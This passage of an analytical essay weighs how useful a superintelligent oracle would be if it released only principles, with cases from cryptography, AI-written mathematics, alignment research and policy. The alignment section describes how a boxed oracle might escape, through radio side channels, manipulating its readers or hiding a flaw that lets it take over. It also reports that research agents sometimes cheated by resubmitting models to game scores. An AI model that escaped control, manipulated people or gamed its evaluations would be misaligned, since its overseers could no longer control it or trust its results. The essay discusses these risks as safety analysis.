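Ilango gets around this by weakening the definition. The new definition requires only that a chosen system of logic, which can be as strong as the usual axioms of mathematics, have no short proof that a simulator does *not* exist. He shows that a single message can then certify a claim, with no setup and no chance of a false claim passing. The method keeps every security property of zero-knowledge whose failure a suitable test could detect. This would suit an oracle that answers the whole world, because it could post one message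 for anyone to check. But the construction is theoretical and depends on three unproven assumptions, which Ilango considers very plausible.

### Google's hidden circuits

Google tried the older kind of zero-knowledge proof on a real result in March 2026. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, secure websites and much else. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm, which dates from the 1990s, and defenders want to know how large. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that either 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the most resource-intensive basic operation) or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates would be enough. They calculated that a machine with under half a million physical qubits could finish in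 minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits were nearly twenty times higher.

Google published its estimates but withheld the circuits, reasoning that defenders need to know how close the threat is and that attackers could use the circuits. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the technique with a program that adds two secret numbers. A proof can show that the program returned 5, but the checker can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's program, the secret input was a circuit for adding two points on an elliptic curve, the most computationally demanding step of the attack. The program tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, counted its qubits and gates, and confirmed that they stayed within the stated limits.

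A bank deciding when to replace its encryption needed only the estimate, so for it the retained share was close to 1. But the circuits did not stay secret for long. The quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson had doubted from the start that withholding them would help much, writing in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that once other groups know a smaller circuit exists, they might soon find it.

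About two months later, on 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published open circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that they need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's.

Others then improved on both. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred participants and their AI agents tried to shrink a point-addition circuit, and a program checked and scored each attempt. By 26 July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was less than half of Google's figure. The contest circuit solved a slightly different version of the task, so the comparison is approximate.

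Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) why he had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, his team had published a key technique in a paper about a different algorithm, and Schrottenloher made the connection. Gidney adds that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and that people can sometimes find a solution just because they know one exists. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney now favours open publication.

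The certificate also had a flaw. Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking software to forge a proof for a circuit that supposedly used no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

Google's two months are weak evidence about how long an oracle's secrets would last, because a key part of the method was already in print. A method unrelated to published work might stay hidden for longer. But the number of searchers is growing. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Confirmation from a superintelligent oracle that a statement is true or false would be a much stronger signal than a rumour.

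### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a theorem that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

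If OpenAI had published only the theorem statements, specialists could still have drawn conclusions from them. For instance, they could have used a textbook argument to show from the zeta result that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is at most roughly x^(7/8). But few mathematicians would have relied on an unsupported list. OpenAI had released even less in September, when it announced that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not name them. Some mathematicians complained that they had too little detail and no proofs to verify.

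Faults came to light quickly because the full proofs were available. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Readers who had only the statements of the results could not have found the sign error or seen where the ideas came from. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, experts worked through the nearly 250-page paper and found, according to Scientific American, that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

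About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean in the days after the release. Lean is a programming language that uses the Curry–Howard correspondence to check a proof by checking that a program has the right type. A Lean version is good evidence that a theorem is true as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches the intended one. Mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous claims, which normally takes months or years.

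A proof can be complete and still fail to convey its principle. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. Some of the other manuscripts would have benefited from one. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. A page of key ideas might have been more useful to him than the whole manuscript, though releasing only key ideas would have left different gaps.

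For specialists, the retained share of a key idea in pure mathematics is probably high, partly because delay costs so little. No one falls ill while waiting for a theorem about the zeta function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full proof is worth 100 to a research group and no answer is worth 10. The group has an 80% chance of completing the proof from the idea in a year, at a cost of 2, and a year's delay takes 2% off the value. The idea is then worth

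0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 78.4,

and the retained share is (78.4 − 10) / 90, or 76%. For a proof that consists mostly of a long calculation, the chance of success would be lower, and so would the share.

### What the rule would have to withhold

A principles-only rule withholds nothing from someone who needs only to know whether a claim is true, as SIKE's prospective users did, and almost nothing from a specialist when the idea is also the procedure. It would withhold almost everything useful about a trained neural network. The principle, to adjust a large set of numbers until the errors shrink, is already in textbooks, and nearly all of the network's value lies in the billions of numbers that result. Google's circuits fall in between. Their details took real work, but a computer can score each attempt, so it is easy to assign many AI agents to the problem.

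The hardest case is a dangerous algorithm with a short idea behind it. Suppose an oracle discovered how to break elliptic-curve encryption on an ordinary laptop, and the idea was as brief as "use Kani's theorem". A rule that allowed principles but not recipes would let the oracle state the idea, and specialists at any large intelligence agency could work out the algorithm from it. Withholding the algorithm would achieve little unless the operator also withheld the idea and released at most the finding that the encryption can be broken, with a zero-knowledge proof.

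Even a bare "yes" might be too much to publish. Long and colleagues cite a draft NIST plan that would disallow today's vulnerable methods only after 2035, whereas Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits in two months. That posed no immediate danger because no existing quantum computer is large enough to run the circuits. But if the operator announced an attack that runs on a laptop, thieves might have a working method years before banks had finished replacing their encryption. The operator would then have to withhold the whole answer, including the "yes", from the public and warn a few standards bodies and software makers in confidence so they could start replacing the vulnerable methods.

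## Help with AI alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of it is mathematics and code, so a short idea might be as useful here as it is in cryptography. But researchers could ask an oracle for several different things, and a principles-only rule would affect them differently.

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it abandons a true statement when a user disagrees. The company could ask the oracle which problem matters most, and learn that it should leave sycophancy alone for now and look at what the chatbot does when it operates other software. The rule allows this whole answer, because it is a verdict. The company could also ask why its training method fails. The answer might be that the people who rated the chatbot's replies preferred the ones that agreed with them. The rule allows all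 of this answer too, because an explanation of this kind is by definition a principle.

A more mathematical researcher could ask the oracle which theorem to prove, perhaps one stating that any system trained in a certain way will give the same answer whatever the user believes. The statement of a theorem is exact, but it is still a general claim with no steps, so the rule should allow the statement and withhold only the proof. Nobody can prove a vague theorem, so an operator who blurred the definitions for safety would destroy most of the answer's value.

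The rule withholds code and experimental designs completely. Its effect on a new training method is harder to judge. The method's principle might be "Train the chatbot to repeat the answer it gives when it doesn't know the user's opinion." This leaves out the data, the number of examples, the training settings, and whatever keeps the chatbot from sticking to a wrong answer when the user is right. If most of the method's value lies in those details, the rule loses most of that value, but a well-known thought experiment suggests that very little of the value lies there.

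### The textbook from the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that researchers are on course to fail at alignment. But he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice.

His model for such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. Each layer of a network passes its numbers through an "activation function". For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training starts from the error at the top layer and works downwards, multiplying the correction at each layer by the slope of the function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers the correction has shrunk by a factor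 of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, unless large weights make up for it. The bottom layers then learn almost nothing. The sigmoid was replaced by ReLU, which is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for every positive number, so it doesn't shrink the correction.

A programmer told only to "use max(x, 0)", the ReLU function, could change one line and see the improvement the same day. But it took decades for someone to think of the idea, show that it worked and persuade everyone else. If alignment has solutions as simple as ReLU, an oracle that gives only principles could convey nearly everything in the textbook.

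The textbook is only a metaphor, and Yudkowsky gives no calculation for the six months. His essay also contains a reason to doubt that ideas alone would be enough. Anyone can try ReLU on a small network and start again if it goes wrong. With a system capable of killing everyone, he argues, people get one try, and many of the problems will not appear in weaker systems. One of his examples is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. If the missing settings of an alignment method matter only in a system like that, nobody can safely find them by trial and error.

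The word "robustly" is therefore important. A principle that works across a wide range of settings is nearly as good as the full method, but one that needs careful tuning would be of little use from an oracle that refuses to give numbers.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

A principles-only rule limits what people can do with an answer. Alignment researchers have more often wanted to limit what the oracle can do *through* its answers, which leads to almost the opposite rule. An imaginary dialogue between Alice, who likes oracles, and Bob, who works on alignment, arrives at this second rule in stages.

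Alice says that an AI which only answers questions sounds safe. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its builders can give it a stable goal of only answering questions. The restriction also limits what the AI can achieve. Someone could recover the lost capability by asking the oracle to design an AI that acts in the world, but then there would have been little point in building an oracle.

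Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that currents in its circuits also affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads the answers. Even if she tells it nothing about people, it may deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits, but it could convey more by choosing when to reply, so she fixes the timing too.

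Bob then wonders what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for escaping the danger from AI. Bob doesn't see how she could trust the reply, because an oracle with the wrong goals could pick whichever policy favours a future hostile AI.

Alice finally reaches a design called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance. The oracle writes a proof from those axioms, a simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody ever reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

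Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and says the oracle could take mathematics centuries beyond what people could do. Bob answers that his institute's work doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis, and that most of his colleagues' effort goes into thinking up theorems. They have hardly ever known exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it could be proved, and when this did happen it lasted perhaps a week. If they had owned the oracle from the start, their field would be only a week or a month ahead, while some fields of mathematics would be ahead by decades.

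Alice proposes that the oracle suggest theorems, and perhaps show them the form of a "tiling" agent, which builds successors that keep its goals. This worries Bob more than anything else, because an oracle that outlines a framework for future AI has many ways to influence it, and could hide a flaw in the decision theory that later lets the oracle take over. He mentions several known traps, including blackmail and Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines what an agent does.

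Of the four levels of answer, the provability oracle gives only a verdict. Bob claims that in alignment theory almost all the value of a full answer lies in the choice of theorem, and almost none in the verdict. His "week or a month" is one group's impression of an unusual branch of mathematics, so the number is only a rough guide. His general point has probably become stronger since. If the machine-written proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 are correct, proofs are getting easier to produce, and deciding what to prove becomes a larger part of the remaining work.

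This is awkward for the principles-only rule, which would release the suggested theorem, the part Bob distrusts, and withhold the proof, which a program can check. An operator unsure of the oracle's goals would want the reverse. In alignment research, then, the rule makes sense only for an oracle that people already have good reason to think is honest, the kind the Scientist AI programme hopes to build.

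### Asking for work that people would have done

Another approach is to take away the oracle's reason to influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it. They then described a *counterfactual oracle*, which would still have no motive to give that answer.

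Suppose the operators want to know a company's profit next year. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens and nobody ever sees the oracle's answer. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure happens, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward, and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true profit, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule. One suitable rule is −(F − o)². Its average value is

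−Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²,

where E[F] is the expected profit and Var(F) measures how much the profit might vary around it. The oracle can't change Var(F), so it does best by setting o equal to the expected profit. Only erasures count, so this is the expected profit in a world where nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the oracle gets no reward in any world where there is somebody to manipulate.

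Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read the prediction. The experiment shows that such an oracle accurately predicts a world slightly different from the one its readers live in. It does not show how a superintelligence would respond to the arrangement.

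The design also limits which questions are useful. After an erasure, someone has to do whatever the question is about so that the automatic system has something to compare the answer with. Asking whether a medical treatment works is informative only if doctors would then test it.

In a 2019 post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered prizes totalling $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. He accepted entries for counterfactual oracles and for *low-bandwidth oracles*, which choose from a short list of answers. In his own example, the operators would have a million possible AI safety projects to choose from. They would ask a low-bandwidth oracle which team to fund, pick a second team at random for comparison, and reward the oracle if its team did better over the year. Shortly before the deadline, Armstrong remarked that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the designs, and reminded everyone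 that a question needs an automated way of checking the answer.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) announced that Wei Dai had won the $350 prize for counterfactual oracles. One of his entries proposed asking an oracle for the best posts from some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment. In an erasure, a program would measure how closely the predicted posts resembled the ones readers actually rated highest.

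Armstrong found that the best suggestions for this kind of oracle all had it report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. The design pushes entrants toward such suggestions because a program can't grade alignment research directly but can compare a prediction with research that people later produce. Dai also thought this fairly safe, because readers would see only the sort of thing they would have written anyway.

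A commenter called cousin_it won $150 for finding a flaw. The predicted future may contain a hostile AI, which could write something intended for the people reading the prediction. If several oracles cover overlapping periods, a message from decades ahead could travel back from one oracle to the next. A partial remedy that came out of the discussion is for the operators to stop using all oracles after an erasure until the predicted period is over. That breaks the chain but doesn't stop a hostile AI that arises within a single period.

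A principles-only rule would remove little from these answers. William_S, who shared the low-bandwidth prize with Dai, proposed that people list possible criticisms of a plan for building aligned AI and ask the oracle which one to pursue. They would spend equal time on that criticism and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. The oracle's answer is just an item from their list, so it contains no recipe. Predicted forum posts would lose somewhat more, though much of what people post is argument. The greater limitation is that a prediction of next year's human research saves only about a year, compared with a century for Yudkowsky's textbook.

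### From an idea to a result

Carrying out a research idea and writing a short paper about it took an average of 103 hours in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). The study gave each of 43 recruited researchers a randomly chosen idea about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI the other 24. Neither the researchers nor the 58 other experts who reviewed the papers knew where the ideas came from.

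Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas before execution, on a scale from 1 to 10. After execution, the overall score for the AI's ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4, and the score for the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The difference between the two final scores could be chance, but the AI's steeper fall probably isn't. The AI dates from 2024, so the comparison with humans is out of date. The more lasting finding is that experts who had only read an idea were poor judges of how it would turn out, since scores before and after execution were only weakly related on most measures.

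The researchers carried out the ideas fairly well, making about three changes to each, all to experimental details such as the dataset, the sample size or a missing setting. At the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each project cost about $2,700 in pay. Only one idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent part of the method, and Si and colleagues dropped it. The problem was mainly that the ideas were mediocre, which a reliable oracle could prevent by offering only ideas that work. But these ideas were proposals with planned experiments, closer to a method than to a bare principle, and prompting is among the easiest kinds of AI research to carry out.

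Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, handed the whole job to AI agents. They studied ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, look at the scores and try again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

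(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one of them unimproved got zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's hope that the ideas are simple, at least for the ten failures the audit covered.

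Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 alignment researchers who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

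Another comparison by Chen and colleagues comes closer to measuring a retained share. They started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a principle from an experienced researcher added almost nothing, probably because every agent had already read a survey of the published methods. When they removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of possible improvement the agents achieved fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. An oracle's idea should be better than what a person produces in eight hours, but it has less left to add on problems like these.

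The missing details are also cheap to find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, plus the GPUs. But this approach depends on having a benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have none, and that failures which emerge only over days of work would make each attempt much slower. Agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

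The agents do much worse without a benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an Opus 4.8 agent with six days and $3,000 for its own running costs. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that tabular data has drifted from the kind a model can handle. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups.

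The agents did nearly all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' opening hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the second question, also failed to make a new contribution, but it ran out of money early.

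In such cases, one sentence from an oracle might help a great deal. If a detector is possible, "It can be done, and your second approach was right but your test was too small" would have kept the agent from abandoning the search, without giving it a recipe. But accurate criticism helps only if the reader acts on it. The agents' AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. A human researcher would probably make better use of the same advice.

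The evidence is thin because Kirgis and colleagues used only two papers. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the answers they were reviewing. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team plans to repeat the exercise with stronger models and more papers.

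The studies suggest that the retained share for a new training method differs greatly depending on whether anyone can measure the failure the method is meant to fix. The numbers in this table are invented and use the same scale as before, with the full answer worth 100.

| | Failure with a good benchmark | Failure nobody can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no answer | 70 | 10 |
| Chance of completion | 95% | 30% |
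| Value of a success after the delay | 100 | 90 |
| Cost | 1 | 5 |
| Value with the principle | 97.5 | 29 |
| Retained share | 92% | 21% |

Under the rule, the company loses 2.5 points out of 100 in the first column and 71 in the second. The first loss is small because the agents would have found most of the answer without an oracle.

The second column may even be too generous. It assumes that a failed attempt leaves the company where it started, which is reasonable for bread or a vaccine trial. In alignment, a failure that nobody can measure may look like a success, and a company that believes it has applied the oracle's method may release a system it would otherwise have kept back. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 10, the value with the principle is

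0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × (−50) − 5 = −13,

and the retained share is −26%. The company would have been better off with no answer. The oracle could reduce this danger by also explaining how a failed attempt would differ from a successful one, and that explanation is itself a principle.

### When the idea also makes AI more capable

Even short ideas may not be safe to release. ReLU, for example, made networks easier to train for every purpose, and anyone who heard of it could use it. A textbook that enabled people to build an *aligned* superintelligence in six months would also have to teach them how to build a superintelligence, and a careless reader could skip the chapters on alignment. *AGI Ruin* similarly argues that an algorithm that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one, so a system's abilities extend beyond the tasks its builders had in mind.

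Alignment research has arguably already helped make AI commercially useful. The principle of reinforcement learning from human feedback fits in a sentence: a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT.

Withholding the recipe gives little protection here, because working it out from the principle takes little time or compute. Chen and colleagues needed half an hour on one GPU to test a training idea. The same loop of proposing, training and scoring would work with a capability benchmark instead of a safety benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents already improve models or training code this way.

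One reply is that many alignment answers do little to make the next model more powerful, such as learning that a chatbot flatters people because its raters liked agreement, or that a safety plan depends on a false assumption. Alignment methods can also reduce capability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed this test and scored above zero. But they tested only for losses, so a method that made a model more capable would have passed, and the study can't show how often alignment ideas increase capability.

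A better reply is that alignment researchers need the idea more. Developers who want more capable models get quick and clear feedback, so they can find many of their ideas by search. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly because it lacks such feedback. An idea that serves both purposes might therefore save alignment researchers years and other developers only months. This reply is persuasive if the gap between alignment and capability is what matters. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks any speedup in capabilities is too dangerous. It is also weaker for ideas that search would not have found soon, which are the kind people would want from a superintelligent oracle.

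For alignment research, the operator has to sort answers by their effect on capability, because the level of detail is a poor guide to which are safe to share. The operator could share priorities, criticisms of plans and most explanations of failure with everyone. For a new training method, it would have to ask whether the principle alone would help someone build a stronger system without aligning it. If so, leaving out the settings achieves very little, and the operator would have to either withhold the whole idea or give it, probably with the settings, to a few developers it trusts to use it for alignment.

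## Strategic and policy advice

People would also ask an oracle what to do. A health minister might ask how to prepare for the next epidemic, or a president might ask what to do about AI. "Advice" on such questions can mean at least five different things, and a principles-only rule would allow some of them and exclude others.

Take a government that fears its AI companies are racing to build systems they can't control. It asks the oracle what to do, and the oracle could answer in any of these ways:

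| Kind of advice | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Forecast | "If nobody intervenes, one of the companies will probably lose control of a system within three years." |
| Diagnosis | "Each company hurries because it can't tell whether its rivals would slow down too." |
| Ranking of given options | "Of your four draft schemes, the fourth would work best." |
| General maxim | "Don't rely on a promise that outsiders can't check." |
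| Named action | "By 1 March, Congress should pass a law that makes every company stop training any system that fails a set of safety tests." |

The four draft schemes could come from *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers to pause work when tests reveal dangerous abilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, the developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

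The rule allows forecasts and rankings, which are verdicts, and diagnoses and maxims, which are principles. A strict rule would exclude named actions, which specify who should do what by when, even though they fall well short of recipes because somebody still has to choose the tests, draft the bill and find the votes. How much we would lose under a strict rule depends on how useful the other four kinds of advice are without named actions.

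### The case for naming actions

Some people think advice is useful only when it names an action, because others can then see whether it was followed. A minister can fully agree that she shouldn't rely on promises outsiders can't check and then do nothing, but if the advice is to introduce a bill by 1 March, everyone can see on 2 March whether she did. Much of the best evidence for this view comes from medicine.

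Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, studied 61 family doctors in the Netherlands. The doctors recorded 12,880 decisions covered by 47 recommendations from national guidelines on conditions such as sore throats and high blood pressure. They followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 36% of the time.

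The study was observational, and Grol and colleagues say that it can't establish causes. Some of the difference may also come from the way they counted. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the example of a guideline that tells doctors to see a patient every four weeks, "or sooner if necessary". Doctors and researchers may both be unsure whether this advice has been followed.

However, an experiment by Shekelle and colleagues supports the link. They gave clinicians written descriptions of patients, along with either specific or non-specific guidelines on when to order a test. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the clinicians with specific guidelines ordered more tests for the patients who needed them and fewer for the patients who didn't. So the added detail improved their decisions as well as their adherence to the guidelines, at least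 for patients described in writing.

Psychologists have found something similar in people pursuing their own goals. "I want to exercise more" is a goal. "If it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go straight to the pool" is an if-then plan, which ties an action to an occasion. Researchers measure the benefit of such plans as

d = (average result with a plan − average result without one) / standard deviation,

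where the standard deviation describes how widely people's results vary. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average d of 0.65. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. By 2024, psychologists could draw on 642 tests, in which d ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of result. The plans helped more when people badly wanted to reach the goal and when they rehearsed the plan.

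These results show that details are valuable, but they don't have to come from an adviser. An oracle that gave only principles could tell a swimmer to make an if-then plan, and she could choose the occasion herself, since she knows better than any oracle when she finishes work. She would lose very little by not getting the full plan from the oracle.

The medical studies are also an imperfect test of the rule, because none of them compared clear principles with clear instructions. A vague instruction, such as "Give antibiotics if appropriate", is not the same thing as a principle. The principle that viruses cause most sore throats and antibiotics don't kill viruses gives no instructions, but it is clear, and a doctor can work out a good deal from it.

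### From doctors to governments

It is unclear how far this applies to governments. In *Reversing the pipeline?*, English local officials who used public health guidance from NICE, the body that advises the English health service, made complaints consistent with the doctors' behaviour. One official found the guidance "a little bit vague at times, quite abstract". Another said that the recommendations sometimes described an outcome when he needed an activity that would produce it. But this is evidence of what officials want from advice, which may differ from what they would act on.

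A family doctor who reads a recommendation also carries it out, usually many times a year. A government may make a major decision only once, and it acts through hundreds of people, some of whom can block the decision. If-then plans work best for someone who badly wants the result, but a cabinet may be split on whether it wants the result. However, a ministry employs people to turn general aims into instructions, so it can cope with missing details better than a doctor who has ten minutes for each patient.

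Naming an action can also make advice less likely to succeed. Controversy mattered as much as vagueness in the Dutch study, where doctors followed 35% of controversial recommendations and 68% of the others. A medical recommendation can often become more precise without upsetting anyone, but a finance minister who calls for fairer taxes meets little opposition until she says who will pay more. An adviser who wants the policy to pass might reasonably leave that detail to her.

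### When an insight is enough

In 1935, the US Forest Service adopted a rule that its crews should control every forest fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. The rule specified an actor, an action and a deadline, and the crews tried hard to follow it. In many forests it was a mistake, because small fires burn up dead wood and undergrowth. When crews put out every small fire, that fuel builds up for a huge one. The Forest Service abandoned the rule in the 1970s.

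Bostrom calls an insight a *crucial consideration* if taking it into account would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts. The point about fuel is an example. It fits in a sentence and contains no instructions, but it would have helped the Forest Service far more in 1935 than a better method for reaching fires by ten o'clock. Measuring only how often crews followed the rule would not have revealed the problem.

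The insight was incomplete, because foresters still had to learn which fires to leave alone and when to light small ones on purpose. They also had to consider the towns at the edge of the forest, where letting a fire burn might kill people. One crucial consideration can reverse a plan and the next can reverse it again, so a reader who has heard only one may be worse off than before. An oracle could help by saying in one word, which the rule allows, whether any further consideration would change the answer.

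The American sociologist Carol Weiss found that research often influences government in this indirect way. She distinguished *instrumental use*, in which officials apply a finding to a particular decision, from *conceptual use*, in which research changes how they see a problem. Conceptual use may change officials' decisions for years without their being able to name the study responsible. In the 1970s, Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas interviewed 155 decision-makers in American mental health services. These officials valued research that gave them a workable direction, but also research that challenged what their agencies were already doing.

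Conceptual use is easy to overstate because it is hard to trace, and anyone whose report was ignored can claim that it changed how people think. Conceptual use can also be very slow. Foresters were arguing about the benefits of small fires long before the Forest Service changed its rule. If the government in the first example has only three years before a company loses control of an AI system, an insight that takes thirty years to be accepted will come too late to help. An oracle with a record of being right might persuade people faster, but how far they should let it persuade them depends on whether they can trust it.

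### Choosing between finished plans

An answer can also be very short and still lead directly to action. Suppose a government has two complete draft laws and can't tell which is better. If they are worth A and B, a coin toss gives it (A + B)/2 on average. A correct ranking gives it the larger of the two, so the gain is

|A − B| / 2.

If two drafts are worth 60 and 40, knowing which is better gains the government 10 on average over picking at random. A one-word answer is enough, because the government's own lawyers have already supplied the details and a longer explanation would lead to the same choice, as with the town council and its lead pipes.

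However, the ranking can't give the government a law better than the best draft. If the oracle could write a law worth 100, a complete answer would gain the government 50, and the ranking gains it only a fifth of that. The government can recover some of the loss by writing more drafts. Suppose the value of a draft follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The better of two drafts would be worth about 56 on average, and the best of a thousand about 82. Today's AI systems could produce a thousand drafts cheaply, and the oracle could identify the best with a number between 1 and 1,000. But if all the drafts share a false assumption, the government would still end up with a bad law, and the oracle would do more good by pointing out the assumption.

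The government also has to say what "best" means. A law can save the most lives and also cost the most money, and a single overall ranking doesn't show how the oracle weighed lives against money. It would be safer to ask for a ranking on each measure and let ministers make the trade-off.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

Two appeals in 2026 addressed the same problem in different amounts of detail. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the number of signatures at 1,224. The signatories worried that AI would soon automate AI research and might then advance faster than people could control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's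 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

The letter's diagnosis is that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress across the whole industry. Its request falls between a maxim and a named action because it names an actor, the US government, but sets no deadline, and "support" could mean anything from a speech to a treaty. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

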